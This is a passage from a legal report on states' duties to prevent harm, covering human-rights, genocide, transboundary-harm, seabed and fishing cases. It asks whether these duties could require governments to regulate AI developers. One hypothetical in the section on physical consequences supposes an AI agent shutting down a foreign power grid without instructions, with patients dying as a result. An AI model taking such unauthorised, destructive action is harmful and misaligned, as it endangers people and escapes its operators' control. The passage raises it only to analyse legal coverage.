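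In *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights extended this reasoning to the right to life. For decades, criminal groups, businesses and individuals had dumped, buried and burned waste, much of it hazardous, around Naples and Caserta, mainly on private land. About 2.9 million people live in the affected area, the Terra dei Fuochi ("Land of Fires"). Most earlier pollution cases involved a known plant operating under some set of rules, whereas this pollution came from many sources and the dumping was illegal.

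Italian authorities had known of it since at least the early 1990s. A parliamentary commission reported rising cancer rates in 1996, and in 1997 a former member of one of the criminal groups described the system to parliament, which kept his evidence secret until 2013. In 2011 the US Navy introduced precautions for its staff in the area. Italy's first general measure, adopted in December 2013, covered only agricultural land and irrigation water.

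The European Court of Human Rights did not require proof that the pollution had caused any particular applicant's illness, although Italy argued that such proof was missing. The court found it sufficient that the applicants had lived for a long time in places the state had listed as affected, and so faced a serious, genuine and ascertainable risk. Uncertainty about the pollution's exact effects could not remove the state's duty, which included investigating them. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, a state could use its own failure to investigate as a defence.

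This deals with part of a problem from Corfu Channel, where a government that kept no watch might have escaped responsibility. It also allows a claim before any particular disaster has happened, because the Italian applicants won over a continuing risk. The ILC's rule on duties to prevent an event does not allow this. But the waste released known carcinogens, and the judges stressed that the authorities had long known of the general risk. The judgment therefore gives weaker support for a duty to act on a hazard that experts still dispute.

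Italy could choose its own measures, but its response had to be timely, systematic and coordinated. The judges gave it two years from when the judgment became final to adopt a comprehensive strategy, an independent monitoring mechanism and a public information platform. *Putting Out Fires* (2025), a post from the London barristers' chambers Francis Taylor Building, calls the case the first in which the Court found a violation of the right to life over environmental pollution. That is correct only if the Ümraniye explosion is treated as an industrial accident rather than pollution.

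### What Switzerland's climate law lacked

In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v Switzerland* (2024), an association of older Swiss women complained that weak climate policy endangered their health. The Court found a violation of the same right as in López Ostra. A state's primary duty, it held, is to adopt regulations capable of limiting the present and future effects of climate change, and to apply them in practice. It would check whether the authorities had paid due regard to the need to:

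1. set a timetable for carbon neutrality and a total carbon budget, or an equivalent way of quantifying future emissions;
2. set intermediate targets;
3. provide evidence that they were meeting the targets;
4. keep the targets up to date, using the best available evidence;
5. act in good time and consistently.

The judges would weigh these points together, so one shortcoming would not necessarily put a state in breach. They left governments little discretion over whether to act on climate change and what goals to set, but wide discretion over how to meet them. Switzerland could choose between a fuel tax and stricter building standards, for example, but it could not leave whole years without a target.

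Swiss law required a 20 per cent cut in emissions by 2020 compared with 1990, but the country averaged a cut of about 11 per cent between 2013 and 2020. In June 2021 voters rejected a law for the following decade. Parliament passed a stopgap that ran until 2024, and then a new act with targets starting in 2031, which left 2025 to 2030 uncovered. The government explained that voters had objected to the methods, not to the goal. The European Court of Human Rights replied that the gap existed regardless of how a country organises its lawmaking. The Alabama arbitrators had similarly refused to let Britain use the inadequacy of its own statutes as a defence.

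The judges could be this precise about targets because states had already agreed on temperature goals in the Paris Agreement, and a UN scientific panel had estimated the emissions cuts needed to meet them. But they said the global goals alone were not enough to judge an individual country. A court would find it much harder to limit a government's discretion in a field without agreed goals or measurements.

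Enforcement depends on other governments. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the Council of Europe's member states, supervises how countries carry out judgments but does not prescribe specific measures. According to International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland*, Switzerland paid the €80,000 in costs on time and had a broader climate framework in force by 2025. Swiss authorities maintained that the country already met the judgment's requirements, but campaigners disagreed.

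### Who may complain

Applicants to the European Court of Human Rights must normally show that a state's failure to regulate affects them directly, not just that a law is inadequate. They must also first use the remedies available in their own country. Because climate change affects everyone, individuals who complain about it face a stricter test. They must show that they are highly exposed to its effects and have a pressing need for protection. Four women who applied alongside the Swiss association failed this test, but the association succeeded under a special rule that lets suitable groups represent people threatened by climate change.

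Less than a year later, in the Italian case, the European Court of Human Rights confined that rule to climate change. It rejected applications from associations and from individuals who could not show that they or their relatives had lived in an affected area. A group campaigning against a dangerous technology would probably need to find a person whom the technology had put at risk.

The European Convention also protects only people within a state's jurisdiction, which usually means its territory, so it offers little to victims in other countries. The cyanide from Baia Mare flowed into Hungary, but the applicants in Tătar lived near the plant in Romania.

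### Which developers' home states are exposed

Outside Europe and the Americas, the most relevant treaty is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966, which protects the right to life. The UN Human Rights Committee monitors compliance with it, but can hear individual complaints only against states that have joined a separate protocol.

| Home state | Is it a party to the Covenant? | Where can an individual complain about the right to life? | Is the decision binding? |
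|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Inter-American Commission on Human Rights | No |
| China | No, it signed in 1998 but has not ratified | Nowhere | |
| United Kingdom | Yes | European Court of Human Rights | Yes |
| EU member states | Yes | European Court of Human Rights or the UN Human Rights Committee | Only the Court's |

The United States joined the Covenant in 1992 but not the protocol on individual complaints. It signed but never ratified the American Convention, so nobody can take it to the court that decided the Velásquez case. People can instead petition the Inter-American Commission under the American Declaration of 1948. In 2011 the Commission found that the United States had failed to act with due diligence to protect three girls whose father abducted them in Colorado in 1999, despite a restraining order. The police did not enforce the order although the girls' mother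 repeatedly asked for help, and officers later found the girls dead in his truck. The US Supreme Court had already rejected the mother's claim. The Commission can recommend changes, but the United States does not regard its recommendations as binding.

The United States has also agreed that other states may complain about it to the Human Rights Committee, if they have accepted the same procedure. The procedure leads to conciliation, not a judgment, and no state used it in its first forty years.

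China is a party to several UN human rights treaties, including the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights, which the United States has not ratified. China reports to the UN committees that supervise these treaties, but it has accepted no individual complaints procedure and is not subject to any regional human rights court.

European governments are therefore the most exposed to such claims, although most frontier developers are American or Chinese. A claimant could argue that Britain had failed to regulate Google DeepMind, which is based in London, or that France had failed to regulate the French developer Mistral. The claimant could also complain about a service provided from California, because the duty depends on where the endangered people are and what the government can control, not on the company's nationality. In either case, the claimant would first have to establish that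 the right to life requires states to regulate AI, which the Strasbourg court has not decided. A judgment for the claimant would bind the British or French government but not the United States.

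## The duty to prevent genocide and the capacity to influence, 2007 to 2026

The Genocide Convention of 1948 reaches further than the human rights treaties, which mostly protect people within a state's own jurisdiction. In Article I, its parties undertake to prevent and punish genocide, and the article does not limit this duty to their own territory. Article I does not explain what prevention requires, and Schabas (2025) notes in *Prevention of Genocide* that the Convention gives no other guidance on the scope of the duty. The ICJ gave some guidance in 2007, when it decided Bosnia's case against Serbia, the first that one state had brought against another under the Convention.

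### What Serbia failed to do

Genocide means killing or certain other acts committed with intent to destroy all or part of a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. Bosnian Serb forces took the town of Srebrenica on 11 July 1995 and killed most of their victims within about a week. The judges found that this was genocide but, under the effective control test, not Serbia's own act. They then considered whether Serbia had done enough to stop it.

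Belgrade had financed and supplied the Bosnian Serb army for years. Relations had cooled somewhat by the summer of 1995, but the International Court of Justice found that the political, military and financial links were still very close, and that no other state had comparable influence over the killers. Bosnia did not prove that anyone had told Serbian leaders of the decision to kill the men of Srebrenica, but the court did not require such proof. President Slobodan Milošević knew how deeply the two communities around the town hated each other, and foreign governments were openly alarmed about what might happen. On 14 July, with the killings under way, the European Union's negotiator, Carl Bildt, pressed Milošević to get aid workers and the Red Cross into the area.

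Serbia could not show that it had taken any initiative to prevent the Srebrenica massacre, and the International Court of Justice held by twelve votes to three that it had broken its duty to prevent genocide. *International Court Rules That Serbia is Not Responsible for Genocide* (Dworkin, 2007) describes the breach as a failure to use influence. Serbia was responsible for its own inaction, as Mexico had been in the Janes case, but the killers at Srebrenica were foreigners in another country.

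### How the test works

The duty to prevent genocide is an obligation of conduct. It begins when a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. The state must then use all means reasonably available to it to prevent genocide as far as possible. It breaches the duty if it manifestly fails to take measures that were within its power and might have helped.

How much a state must do to prevent genocide depends mainly on its capacity to influence the people who are likely to commit it or are already doing so. The judges said that this capacity depends on the state's distance from the events and on its political and other links with the main actors. The American lawyers in the Alabama case had likewise wanted the law to require more of a powerful neutral state than of a weak one. A state may use only the means that international law permits, so the duty to prevent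 genocide does not authorise it to invade.

A state cannot defend itself by proving that its efforts would have failed. The judges reasoned that such a claim is generally difficult to prove, and that several states acting together might have prevented a genocide that none of them could have stopped alone. Without this rule, each government could excuse its inaction by pointing to that of the others.

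Judge Leonid Skotnikov, who voted against the finding, objected that the majority had replaced control, which a court can assess, with the vague and subjective idea of influence. His objection has some force, because almost every government has some influence over events abroad and the majority did not say how much is enough. Serbia's links to the Bosnian Serb army were so close that the judges did not have to decide a marginal case.

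The judges also held in 2007 that a state must act as soon as it should know of a serious risk of genocide, but that it could be responsible for breaching this duty only if genocide, or a related crime such as an attempt, took place. The ILC's articles set the same rule for duties to prevent an event.

### Why Bosnia received no compensation

Bosnia proved that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent genocide but received no money. To award compensation for the deaths, the judges needed a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between Serbia's failure and the killings. That required enough certainty that Serbia would have averted the genocide if it had done its duty. Serbia had considerable influence, but nobody had shown that using it would have prevented the genocide.

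The judges therefore set a stricter test for compensation than for breach. It was enough for breach that Serbia's efforts might have helped, but to receive compensation Bosnia had to show that they would have succeeded. So a state can be found responsible for a breach and still owe no compensation, most likely when it has influence over the killers but no command over them. The judges held by thirteen votes to two that their declaration of the breach was sufficient satisfaction, a form of reparation for injuries that money does not repair. Bosnia itself had suggested such a declaration.

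The ICJ could have reached a different result. The commissioners in the Janes case had valued the distress that Mexico's own failure caused separately from the murder, and the ICJ could have done something similar for the survivors of Srebrenica. It could also have reduced the award to reflect the chance that Serbian pressure would have failed.

In a later case the Court was more generous to the claimant. Uganda had occupied the Ituri district of the Democratic Republic of the Congo and failed in its duty as an occupying power to prevent violence there by others, including rebel groups. When the Court assessed reparation in 2022, it said that the causal link required could vary with the rule a state had broken. For injuries in Ituri, it required Uganda to prove that its failure had not caused them. It ordered Uganda to pay $325 million for all its breaches in the war. Uganda had authority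 over the district, whereas Serbia had only influence over a foreign army. A government with legal power over the source of a danger may therefore get less protection from the 2007 rule than Serbia did.

### Myanmar, 2019 to 2026

The Gambia sued Myanmar in November 2019 over its army's operations against the Rohingya, a mainly Muslim minority. The worst violence came in August 2017, but a 2015 report by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum had already described the Rohingya as at grave risk of further mass atrocities and even genocide (D'Alessandra and Singh, 2022). Published warnings like this make it hard for any government to argue that it could not have known of the danger.

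On 19 November 2026, the International Court of Justice held by nine votes to six that Myanmar had itself committed genocide, the first time it had made such a finding against a state. Myanmar did not dispute that its security forces' conduct was attributable to the state. The court also found that Myanmar had failed to prevent genocide by civilians who acted alongside those forces, according to a client note by the law firm Akin, *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026).

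The judges applied the 2007 test, including the capacity to influence, and treated prevention as a due diligence obligation in its own right. According to Akin, they added that a state may not wait passively for a genocide to be completed. Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026), another firm's commentary, says the judges required fully conclusive evidence of genocide itself, but for the failure to prevent it they required a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation. Because Myanmar controlled much of the evidence and had not cooperated, the judges followed the rule in Corfu Channel and drew inferences more freely, which helped the claimant.

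The capacity-to-influence test is easier to apply to Myanmar than to Serbia. The civilians were on Myanmar's territory, beside its own soldiers, where a government has about as much influence as it can have. The judgment confirms the test but does not clarify how it applies to a distant state with weaker links.

The Court's judgment on Myanmar may have changed the rule on when a state breaches the duty to prevent genocide. Pavlopoulos (2026), in *The Obligation to Prevent Genocide*, reads the Court as recognising that a state may breach the duty when there is a serious risk of genocide. If later judges follow that reading, a claimant will not always have to wait for the killing to begin. But the genocide in Myanmar had already happened, so the outcome did not depend on this point.

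The judgment also allows a state to bring a claim before any harm occurs. Article V requires states to enact the laws needed to give effect to the Convention. The judges held that Myanmar's failure to do so was a separate breach and ordered it to comply.

The judges ordered restitution, and compensation for whatever restitution cannot repair, but left the amount to a later phase. Myanmar has two years to report on what it has done, according to the Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026). The later phase may clarify little about causation in failures to prevent genocide, because Myanmar owes reparation mainly for what its own forces did.

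### Nicaragua's case against Germany

In March 2024, Nicaragua brought a case accusing Germany of failing to prevent genocide in Gaza and of facilitating it, mainly by supplying arms to Israel. Israel denies committing genocide, and South Africa's separate case against it is pending. Nicaragua's ambassador argued in September 2026 that Germany should have known of a serious risk and used all reasonable measures, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Nicaragua maintains German arms exports to Israel violate international law*. Germany is Israel's second-largest arms supplier after the United States, so Nicaragua can point to a strong military link. But a supplier's influence over another government's war is much harder to measure than Serbia's influence over an army it had helped to create.

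In April 2024 the judges refused to order Germany to suspend its military aid to Israel. They noted that the value of German export licences had fallen from about €200 million in October 2023 to about €1 million in March 2024. They also declined to drop the case and reminded states of the duty to prevent genocide in the terms of the 2007 test. In September 2026 Julia Monar, who represents Germany, told the judges that since 2024 the country had authorised no weapons of war for Israel that could be used in Gaza, according to Arab News' *Germany fights Gaza genocide claims at the top UN court*.

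Germany wants the judges to dismiss the case before they consider whether it did enough. It says that Nicaragua gave it less than a month to reply before suing, according to Arab News. It also argues that much of the claim falls outside the Court's jurisdiction under the Convention, according to a second Reuters report, published in The Straits Times as *Germany asks UN top court to throw out Israel arms export case*. In 2024 Germany raised the further problem that the judges may be unable to find that it failed to prevent genocide without first deciding whether Israel, which is not a party to the case, committed it. The same kind of problem stopped Italy's claim to the Albanian gold in 1954. In September 2026 Reuters expected a ruling on the objections later that year and, if the case survives, a final judgment only years afterwards.

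### The case for applying the test to AI

A government has far more influence over an AI developer in its own territory than Serbia had over the Bosnian Serb army. It can pass laws, require licences and send inspectors, although governments differ in which of these powers they have adopted. Distance is no obstacle, and international law generally allows a state to regulate companies at home. On every factor the judges listed in 2007, the developer's home state would be among the states with the heaviest duty.

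The test also depends partly on the state's links to the people causing the danger, and it does not require the victims to be in the state's territory. A family in Kenya injured by an American AI model would have little prospect of a successful claim under most human rights treaties. If the 2007 reasoning applied, Kenya could argue that the United States had influence over the developer and failed to use it.

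The rule against pleading futility might be the most valuable part of the 2007 reasoning. A government that declines to restrain its developers can say that a rival country's companies would build the same system anyway. Under that rule, this would be no defence to the breach, because several governments acting together might have prevented the harm. The argument could still affect compensation, because if people could have obtained an equally dangerous model elsewhere, the home state could argue that its own restraint would have changed nothing.

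The obstacle in Nicaragua's case would seldom arise with a private developer, since a developer is not a state. A court can make findings about a company's conduct without the company's consent, as the arbitrators did with the Trail smelter.

### The case against

The main objection to applying the capacity-to-influence test to AI comes from the 2007 judgment. The judges confined their reasoning to the Genocide Convention. They mentioned other treaties that contain duties to prevent, including the conventions on torture and terrorist bombings, and said the content of each duty depended on the treaty's wording. They expressly declined to decide whether states have a general obligation to prevent others from breaking international law. If the test does not automatically apply to those other treaties, it is difficult to apply to AI, for which states have made no comparable promise.

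The gravity of genocide may also explain why the duty is so broad. States recognise genocide as a crime that no circumstances justify, and the Convention defines it. "Harm from AI", by contrast, could mean anything from a defamatory chatbot to a pandemic, and governments have not agreed which of these they must prevent. In his statement to the ILC, Oyarzábal warned against generalising elements of due diligence that are too closely tied to one field, because doing so could distort the rule.

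The 2007 judges had in mind people who were preparing a crime and whom political or financial pressure might deter, whereas an AI developer may cause harm by mistake. To prevent mistakes, a government needs engineers and inspection rules more than diplomatic leverage. Influence still matters, because a government can use it to make a company run safety tests, but the 2007 judgment gives little guidance on what competent regulation would involve.

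The duty to prevent genocide already covers some uses of AI. The judges in the Myanmar case found that the army had organised a network of Facebook accounts that spread hostility towards the Rohingya, according to Aceris Law. If an army used an AI model to plan a genocide, and the developer's home government knew of the serious risk, the Convention would require that government to use the means it had, such as cutting off the army's access to the model. Nicaragua makes a similar argument about German arms, so a judgment in that case could clarify how much a supplier's home state must do.

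Even then, a claimant would struggle to get a hearing. The United States and China are both parties to the Convention, but each has a reservation to Article IX, the clause that lets states bring disputes to the ICJ. A successful claimant couldn't count on enforcement either. The Security Council may act when a state ignores a judgment, but it has never used that power, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026). Either country could also veto any attempt.

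The objections are stronger on whether a duty exists than on how to measure it. The 2007 judgment cannot by itself create an obligation to prevent AI disasters. But if a treaty or custom did impose one, the judgment's capacity-to-influence test would be a sensible way to decide how much each government had to do, and the states where the developers work would have to do the most. The most likely existing source of such an obligation is the customary duty to prevent transboundary harm, which applies to dangerous activities even if nobody intends the damage.

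## Licensing, impact assessment and supervision of private operators, 2001 to 2018

A duty to take reasonable care is hard to enforce if nobody has specified what it requires of a government. In 2001 the International Law Commission divided the duty to prevent transboundary harm into steps that another state can check, such as licensing the activity and having its risks assessed beforehand. International courts later applied similar steps to a pulp mill, a border road, seabed miners and fishing fleets, most of them privately operated.

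### The Prevention Articles

The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001), or Prevention Articles, are separate from its articles on state responsibility. They contain primary rules about what a government must do while an activity is still only dangerous. Under Article 3, the state of origin must take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant transboundary harm, or at least to minimise the risk. The International Law Commission (2001) explained in its commentary that this is an obligation of due diligence. The main steps are:

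1. The state must require its permission before anyone starts the activity or makes a major change to it. It must also bring existing activities into the system and, if necessary, withdraw permission from an operator that breaks the conditions.
2. It must base its decision on an assessment of the possible harm abroad. The operator may carry out the assessment, but the Commission expected an authority chosen by the state to evaluate it, and the state to accept responsibility for that authority's conclusions.
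3. If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, the state must notify the countries likely to suffer it and send them the technical information. It must then wait up to six months for their reply before it decides.
4. It must consult those countries about safeguards if they ask. They have no veto, but a state that goes ahead without agreement must still take their interests into account.
5. While the activity lasts, the states must exchange information about its risks, and the state of origin must keep monitoring it.

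A country that has received no notice can demand one if it documents reasonable grounds for thinking it is at risk. During the consultations that may follow, the state of origin must, on request, introduce feasible safeguards and, where appropriate, suspend the activity for a reasonable time. It must also prepare contingency plans and warn its neighbours immediately in an emergency.

When a private company conducts a hazardous activity, the state's obligation is limited to setting up a suitable regulatory framework and applying it. The Commission expected states to take the care of a good government, which has adequate laws, employs enough staff to monitor dangerous operators, and keeps up with new technology. Ultra-hazardous activities require much more care. Even a poor state must monitor hazardous activities in its territory to at least a minimal degree.

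The Commission also went further than the ICJ had in Corfu Channel on the duty to look for dangers. Under Article 3, a government must take appropriate and continuing steps to find out which activities carry a risk of significant harm, without waiting for a warning.

Article 14 is a serious weakness in the case of advanced technology, because it lets a state withhold industrial secrets, intellectual property and information vital to its national security. The state must still cooperate in good faith and disclose as much as it can, such as a general description of the risk and the possible harm. A neighbouring state could therefore learn that a danger exists without being able to judge whether the safeguards work.

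States have not turned the articles into a treaty. Pemmaraju, who guided the Commission's work on the subject, writes in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2023) that the General Assembly only took note of them. A claimant therefore has to show that custom, or a treaty that binds the defendant, also requires a particular step.

### How much risk is enough

The articles apply only to activities that involve a risk of causing significant transboundary harm. "Significant" harm is more than detectable but need not be serious or substantial, so the threshold is lower than the "serious consequence" required in Trail Smelter. The harm must have a real detrimental effect on, for example, health, industry, property, farming or the environment, and that effect must be measurable by objective standards.

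Risk combines the probability of an accident with the size of the harm. The definition includes a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm, but not a very low probability of harm that is merely significant. It therefore covers both a cement works that will almost certainly damage a neighbour's orchards and a nuclear reactor that will probably never melt down. The Commission gave no formula for combining probability and harm. It also decided against a list of dangerous activities, partly because new technology would soon make one outdated.

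Whether the articles apply depends on how a properly informed observer would have judged the danger. They can cover a product that its company sincerely believes is safe, but not a danger that no informed observer could have recognised. An activity that seemed safe when it began can also come under the articles if new scientific knowledge reveals a danger.

Much of the concern about frontier AI is about disasters that people consider unlikely but very large, so the definition of risk could fit them. But informed observers disagree about how likely those disasters are, and there is no long record of accidents to estimate the probability from. The commentary helps a little, since it says that due care may include precautions against serious or irreversible damage even without full scientific certainty.

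### The limit to physical consequences

Article 1 restricts the articles to harm that activities cause "through their physical consequences", a condition that is harder for AI to meet. The Commission left out harm from monetary, social and economic policies to keep the subject manageable. For example, the articles do not apply if a central bank raises interest rates and exporters in a neighbouring country go bankrupt.

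Both the activity and the way it causes harm must be physical. The Commission gave the example of a weapons stockpile. The articles cover the danger that the stockpile will explode by accident, because that danger comes from the materials in it, but not the danger that somebody will use the weapons in a war.

This limit excludes many of the harms that people attribute to AI, including lost jobs, defamation, election propaganda, most fraud and a financial panic set off by trading software. These harms may be severe, but they reach victims through information and markets. The articles clearly cover a data centre whose generators pollute the air across a border, although that pollution has little to do with what the computers are doing.

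Some of the worst possible harms are harder to classify. Suppose a chatbot helps a terrorist make a pathogen that spreads to other countries. The epidemic is physical, but it depends on a person's decision to use the information, much as a war depends on a decision to use stockpiled weapons, so the articles probably do not cover the developer's activity. If AI software ran a laboratory and released the same pathogen by mistake, the articles probably would apply, because the laboratory's work is physically hazardous. But the main duty would fall on the state where the laboratory is, which may not be the developer's home state.

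An AI agent that shuts down a foreign power grid without instructions is a more doubtful case. The developer's home state could argue that running a model is information processing and has no physical quality comparable to that of explosives. The injured state could answer that computers are physical machines, that nobody chose to attack the grid and that hospital patients died when the power failed. The stockpile example partly supports this answer because an agent's tendency to take unintended steps is a danger of the product itself, not of a later decision to misuse it. But the Commission was thinking of the properties of materials, and a court would have to stretch the text to include a program's behaviour.

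A claimant who fails this test could still win, but would need separate evidence that states accept a duty to prevent the kind of harm in question. The Commission adopted the limit for convenience, without finding that customary law went no further, and Article 18 preserves states' other obligations under treaties and custom.

### A pulp mill on the River Uruguay

The ICJ tested some of these steps in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay, whose border follows the River Uruguay. Maljean-Dubois and Richard, in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*, trace the dispute to two mills planned near the Uruguayan city of Fray Bentos. The Spanish backers of one abandoned it in September 2006, but the Finnish company Botnia went ahead with the other, called Orion. Uruguay had authorised Orion in 2005 over strenuous Argentine objections, according to Payne's *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), and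 the mill began producing pulp in November 2007.

Argentina and Uruguay agreed in a 1975 treaty to protect the River Uruguay and to notify a joint commission of any project that might significantly affect it. In *Case Concerning Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), the International Court of Justice held by thirteen votes to one that Uruguay had broken its procedural obligations. Uruguay had issued the first environmental permits for the mills without first informing the commission, and had allowed construction to begin while the two governments were still negotiating.

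The judges also held, by eleven votes to three, that Uruguay had protected the river adequately. The treaty required due diligence, which they said meant adopting suitable rules and "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement". That included monitoring private operators as well as public ones, so Uruguay could not have met its duty just by passing a law and leaving Botnia to follow it. But Argentina had to prove that Uruguay had failed in this duty, and the judges found Argentina's evidence of pollution insufficient. For example, Argentina blamed the mill for an outbreak of algae in February 2009 but did not establish that the mill had caused it.

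Argentina had argued that a precautionary approach required Uruguay to prove that the mill was safe. The Court accepted that precaution might be relevant to interpreting the treaty, but did not reverse the burden of proof. Two dissenters, Awn Al-Khasawneh and Bruno Simma, complained that the Court had judged complicated scientific evidence without appointing its own experts, although it had done so in Corfu Channel. Their criticism would apply even more strongly to a dispute over an AI model, because the parties' experts might disagree even about how to test it.

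Argentina's win on procedure had almost no practical effect. The judges held that declaring the breach was sufficient satisfaction and awarded no compensation. They refused to order the mill dismantled, reasoning that Uruguay had been free to build it once the negotiations had failed. A state can therefore keep a project even after breaching its duty to notify and consult.

### Impact assessment as a general duty

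The part of the judgment with the widest effect concerns environmental impact assessment, the study of a project's likely effects before it begins. The judges said that states had accepted the practice so widely that general international law might now require it when a proposed industrial activity could have a significant adverse effect across a border, particularly on a shared resource. A state that approved such a project without an assessment would not have exercised due diligence.

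The judges added that the assessment must be done before the project starts and that monitoring must continue throughout the project's life. But they held that general international law does not specify what an assessment must contain, and they left this largely to each state. A government could therefore try to satisfy the duty with a thin assessment, although it would still have to prepare it with due care.

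The International Court of Justice ruled again on the duty to assess environmental impact on 16 December 2015, in two joined cases between Costa Rica and Nicaragua about the San Juan River. It extended the duty from industrial projects to any proposed activity that may cause significant transboundary harm. Under the ruling, a state must first check whether there is a risk of such harm. If there is, it must carry out a full assessment. If the assessment confirms the risk, the state must notify and consult the other state.

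The judges found that Nicaragua's planned dredging of the river posed no risk of significant harm to Costa Rica, so Nicaragua did not need a full assessment. Costa Rica had built a road near the river, much of it along the bank, without first assessing the effects. It pleaded an emergency and relied on studies made after construction began, but the judges rejected both arguments and found a breach. They did not find that the road had caused Nicaragua significant harm, since it contributed at most two per cent of the river's sediment. The only remedy Nicaragua received was a declaration of the breach.

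The 2015 judgment is useful to a state that fears a future disaster. The court found that Costa Rica had breached a separate duty by failing to assess the road's environmental impact, even though Nicaragua could not prove serious damage. The ILC's rule on when a state breaches a duty to prevent an event would not delay a claim based on a failure to assess. Both river cases, however, involved ordinary environmental harm, so a claimant would still have to persuade a court that the duty covers the release of an AI model.

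In February 2018 the International Court of Justice ordered Nicaragua to pay Costa Rica $378,890.59, the Court's first award of compensation for environmental damage. The award covered damage and expenses caused by Nicaragua's own unlawful activities on Costa Rican territory, not by a failure to supervise others.

### Private companies on the seabed

No state owns the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, known as the Area. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea calls the Area and its minerals the common heritage of mankind, and the International Seabed Authority controls mining there. A private company may apply for a contract only if a state that has joined the Convention sponsors it. The company must have that state's nationality or be under the effective control of the state or its nationals. If it has the nationality of one state but is controlled by another state or that state's nationals,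 it may need more than one sponsor.

In 2008 companies sponsored by Nauru and Tonga applied to explore for minerals. Nauru had hoped to limit the costs of sponsorship, and it pointed out that liability for damage to the ocean could cost a small developing country more than it had. The Authority's council sought an advisory opinion at Nauru's suggestion, but replaced Nauru's specific questions with three more general ones.

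In *Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area* (2011), eleven judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's Seabed Disputes Chamber unanimously explained that sponsorship makes treaty rules effective for companies that only domestic law can bind directly. The sponsoring state promises to ensure that its contractor complies, and uses its power over the contractor to do so. A state takes on this duty by choosing to sponsor a contractor, which it is never required to do. The contractor's nationality alone does not create the duty.

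The judges held that the responsibility "to ensure" compliance is an obligation of due diligence. They described this as a middle course, because it would be unreasonable to make a state liable for every violation by a company but unsatisfactory to let the state rely only on the rule that private conduct is not attributable to it.

The standard of care must be "more severe for the riskier activities", so a sponsor has to take more care over commercial mining than over exploration, and more over exploration than over a preliminary search. The duty also includes precaution, so a sponsor that disregards plausible signs of danger is in breach even if the scientific evidence is insufficient. This goes further than Pulp Mills, where the ICJ said only that precaution might help to interpret the river treaty.

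A sponsor cannot perform the duty just by signing a contract with the company. Other states could not rely on a private contract, which might also be secret. The sponsor needs laws, regulations and administrative measures that:

- make the contractor's obligations enforceable;
- remain in force for as long as the contractor has a contract with the Authority;
- are at least as strict as the Authority's own environmental rules;
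- change when standards change.

Active supervision, financial checks and penalties may also be necessary, depending on the country's legal system. Within these limits, a government may choose its own methods as long as it acts reasonably and in good faith.

The sponsor also has direct obligations that do not depend on the contractor's conduct. It must help the Authority to control mining, follow the best environmental practices and give victims of pollution a way to claim compensation under its domestic law. The judges described impact assessment as a general duty under customary international law, and thought the ICJ's reasoning in Pulp Mills could apply to areas outside any state's territory.

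### Who pays when a contractor causes damage

The judges rejected strict liability for the sponsoring state. A claimant must show that the state failed in its own duty, that damage occurred and that the failure caused the damage. A court may not presume this causal link. If the state has taken all necessary and appropriate measures to make its contractor comply, it is not liable for damage that the contractor causes by breaking the rules. This exemption does not apply to breaches of the state's direct obligations.

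The protection gives governments a strong reason to pass and apply mining laws, but it can leave victims without full compensation. Suppose a contractor causes $500 million of damage but can pay only $100 million, and its sponsor supervised it properly. Nobody has to pay the remaining $400 million. The same could happen if the sponsor was careless but better supervision would not have prevented the damage. Some governments had argued that the sponsor should cover the shortfall. The judges refused to read such a rule into the Convention and suggested that the Authority consider a trust fund instead.

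A sponsoring state that neglects its duties may be responsible under customary international law even if no material damage has occurred. It would owe no compensation in that case, but another state could object to its inadequate laws before any accident happened.

### Sponsors of convenience

Nauru's concern about cost raised the question of whether poor countries should have lighter duties than rich ones. The judges held that the general rules on sponsors' responsibility and liability apply equally to both, because companies from rich countries could otherwise escape strict regulation by setting up subsidiaries in poorer ones. They called such countries sponsors "of convenience", by analogy with the small states that attract foreign shipowners with lenient rules.

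The duty to take precautions depends on a state's capabilities, so more may be expected of a developed country. The standard depends on the scientific and technical knowledge the state has in the relevant field, not just on whether it is rich or poor.

Equal standards work only among states that have accepted them. The company that Nauru sponsored received an exploration contract in 2011 and later became part of The Metals Company, a Canadian business. In 2025 an American subsidiary of that business applied to the United States, which has never joined the Convention, for permission to mine the international seabed.

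### Fishing fleets and tolerated violations

The seabed opinion interpreted one treaty, and sponsoring states choose to accept the duty, so the duty does not automatically apply to every government with a dangerous company in its territory. The full Tribunal still applied the same reasoning to fishing vessels in an advisory opinion of 2 April 2015. A commission of seven West African states had asked what duties a flag state, the state where a ship is registered, has when its vessels fish illegally in another country's waters.

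The Tribunal held that illegal fishing by a private vessel is not in itself a breach by the flag state. But the flag state must take the measures needed to stop its vessels fishing illegally, including penalties severe enough to deter them. If a coastal state reports a violation, the flag state must investigate, take any necessary action and tell the coastal state what it has done. As with seabed mining, a state that has taken all necessary and appropriate measures is not liable.

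On 12 July 2016, five arbitrators ruled against China in a case the Philippines had brought over the South China Sea. In May 2013, Chinese government ships had accompanied Chinese fishing boats at two reefs in waters where the Philippines had the right to control fishing. The arbitrators found that China had tolerated the fishing and breached its duty to exercise due diligence to prevent it.

The arbitrators also found that Chinese crews had taken endangered species and had broken up coral with their boats' propellers to dig out giant clams. China already had laws protecting endangered species, but the arbitrators saw no sign that it had enforced them against these crews, and held that due diligence requires enforcing rules as well as adopting them. China could hardly claim that it didn't know what the crews were doing, since its official vessels had been protecting the fishing boats. It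 had refused to take part in the arbitration and rejected the award as null and void.

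## Cyber operations and services that cross borders, 2013 to 2026

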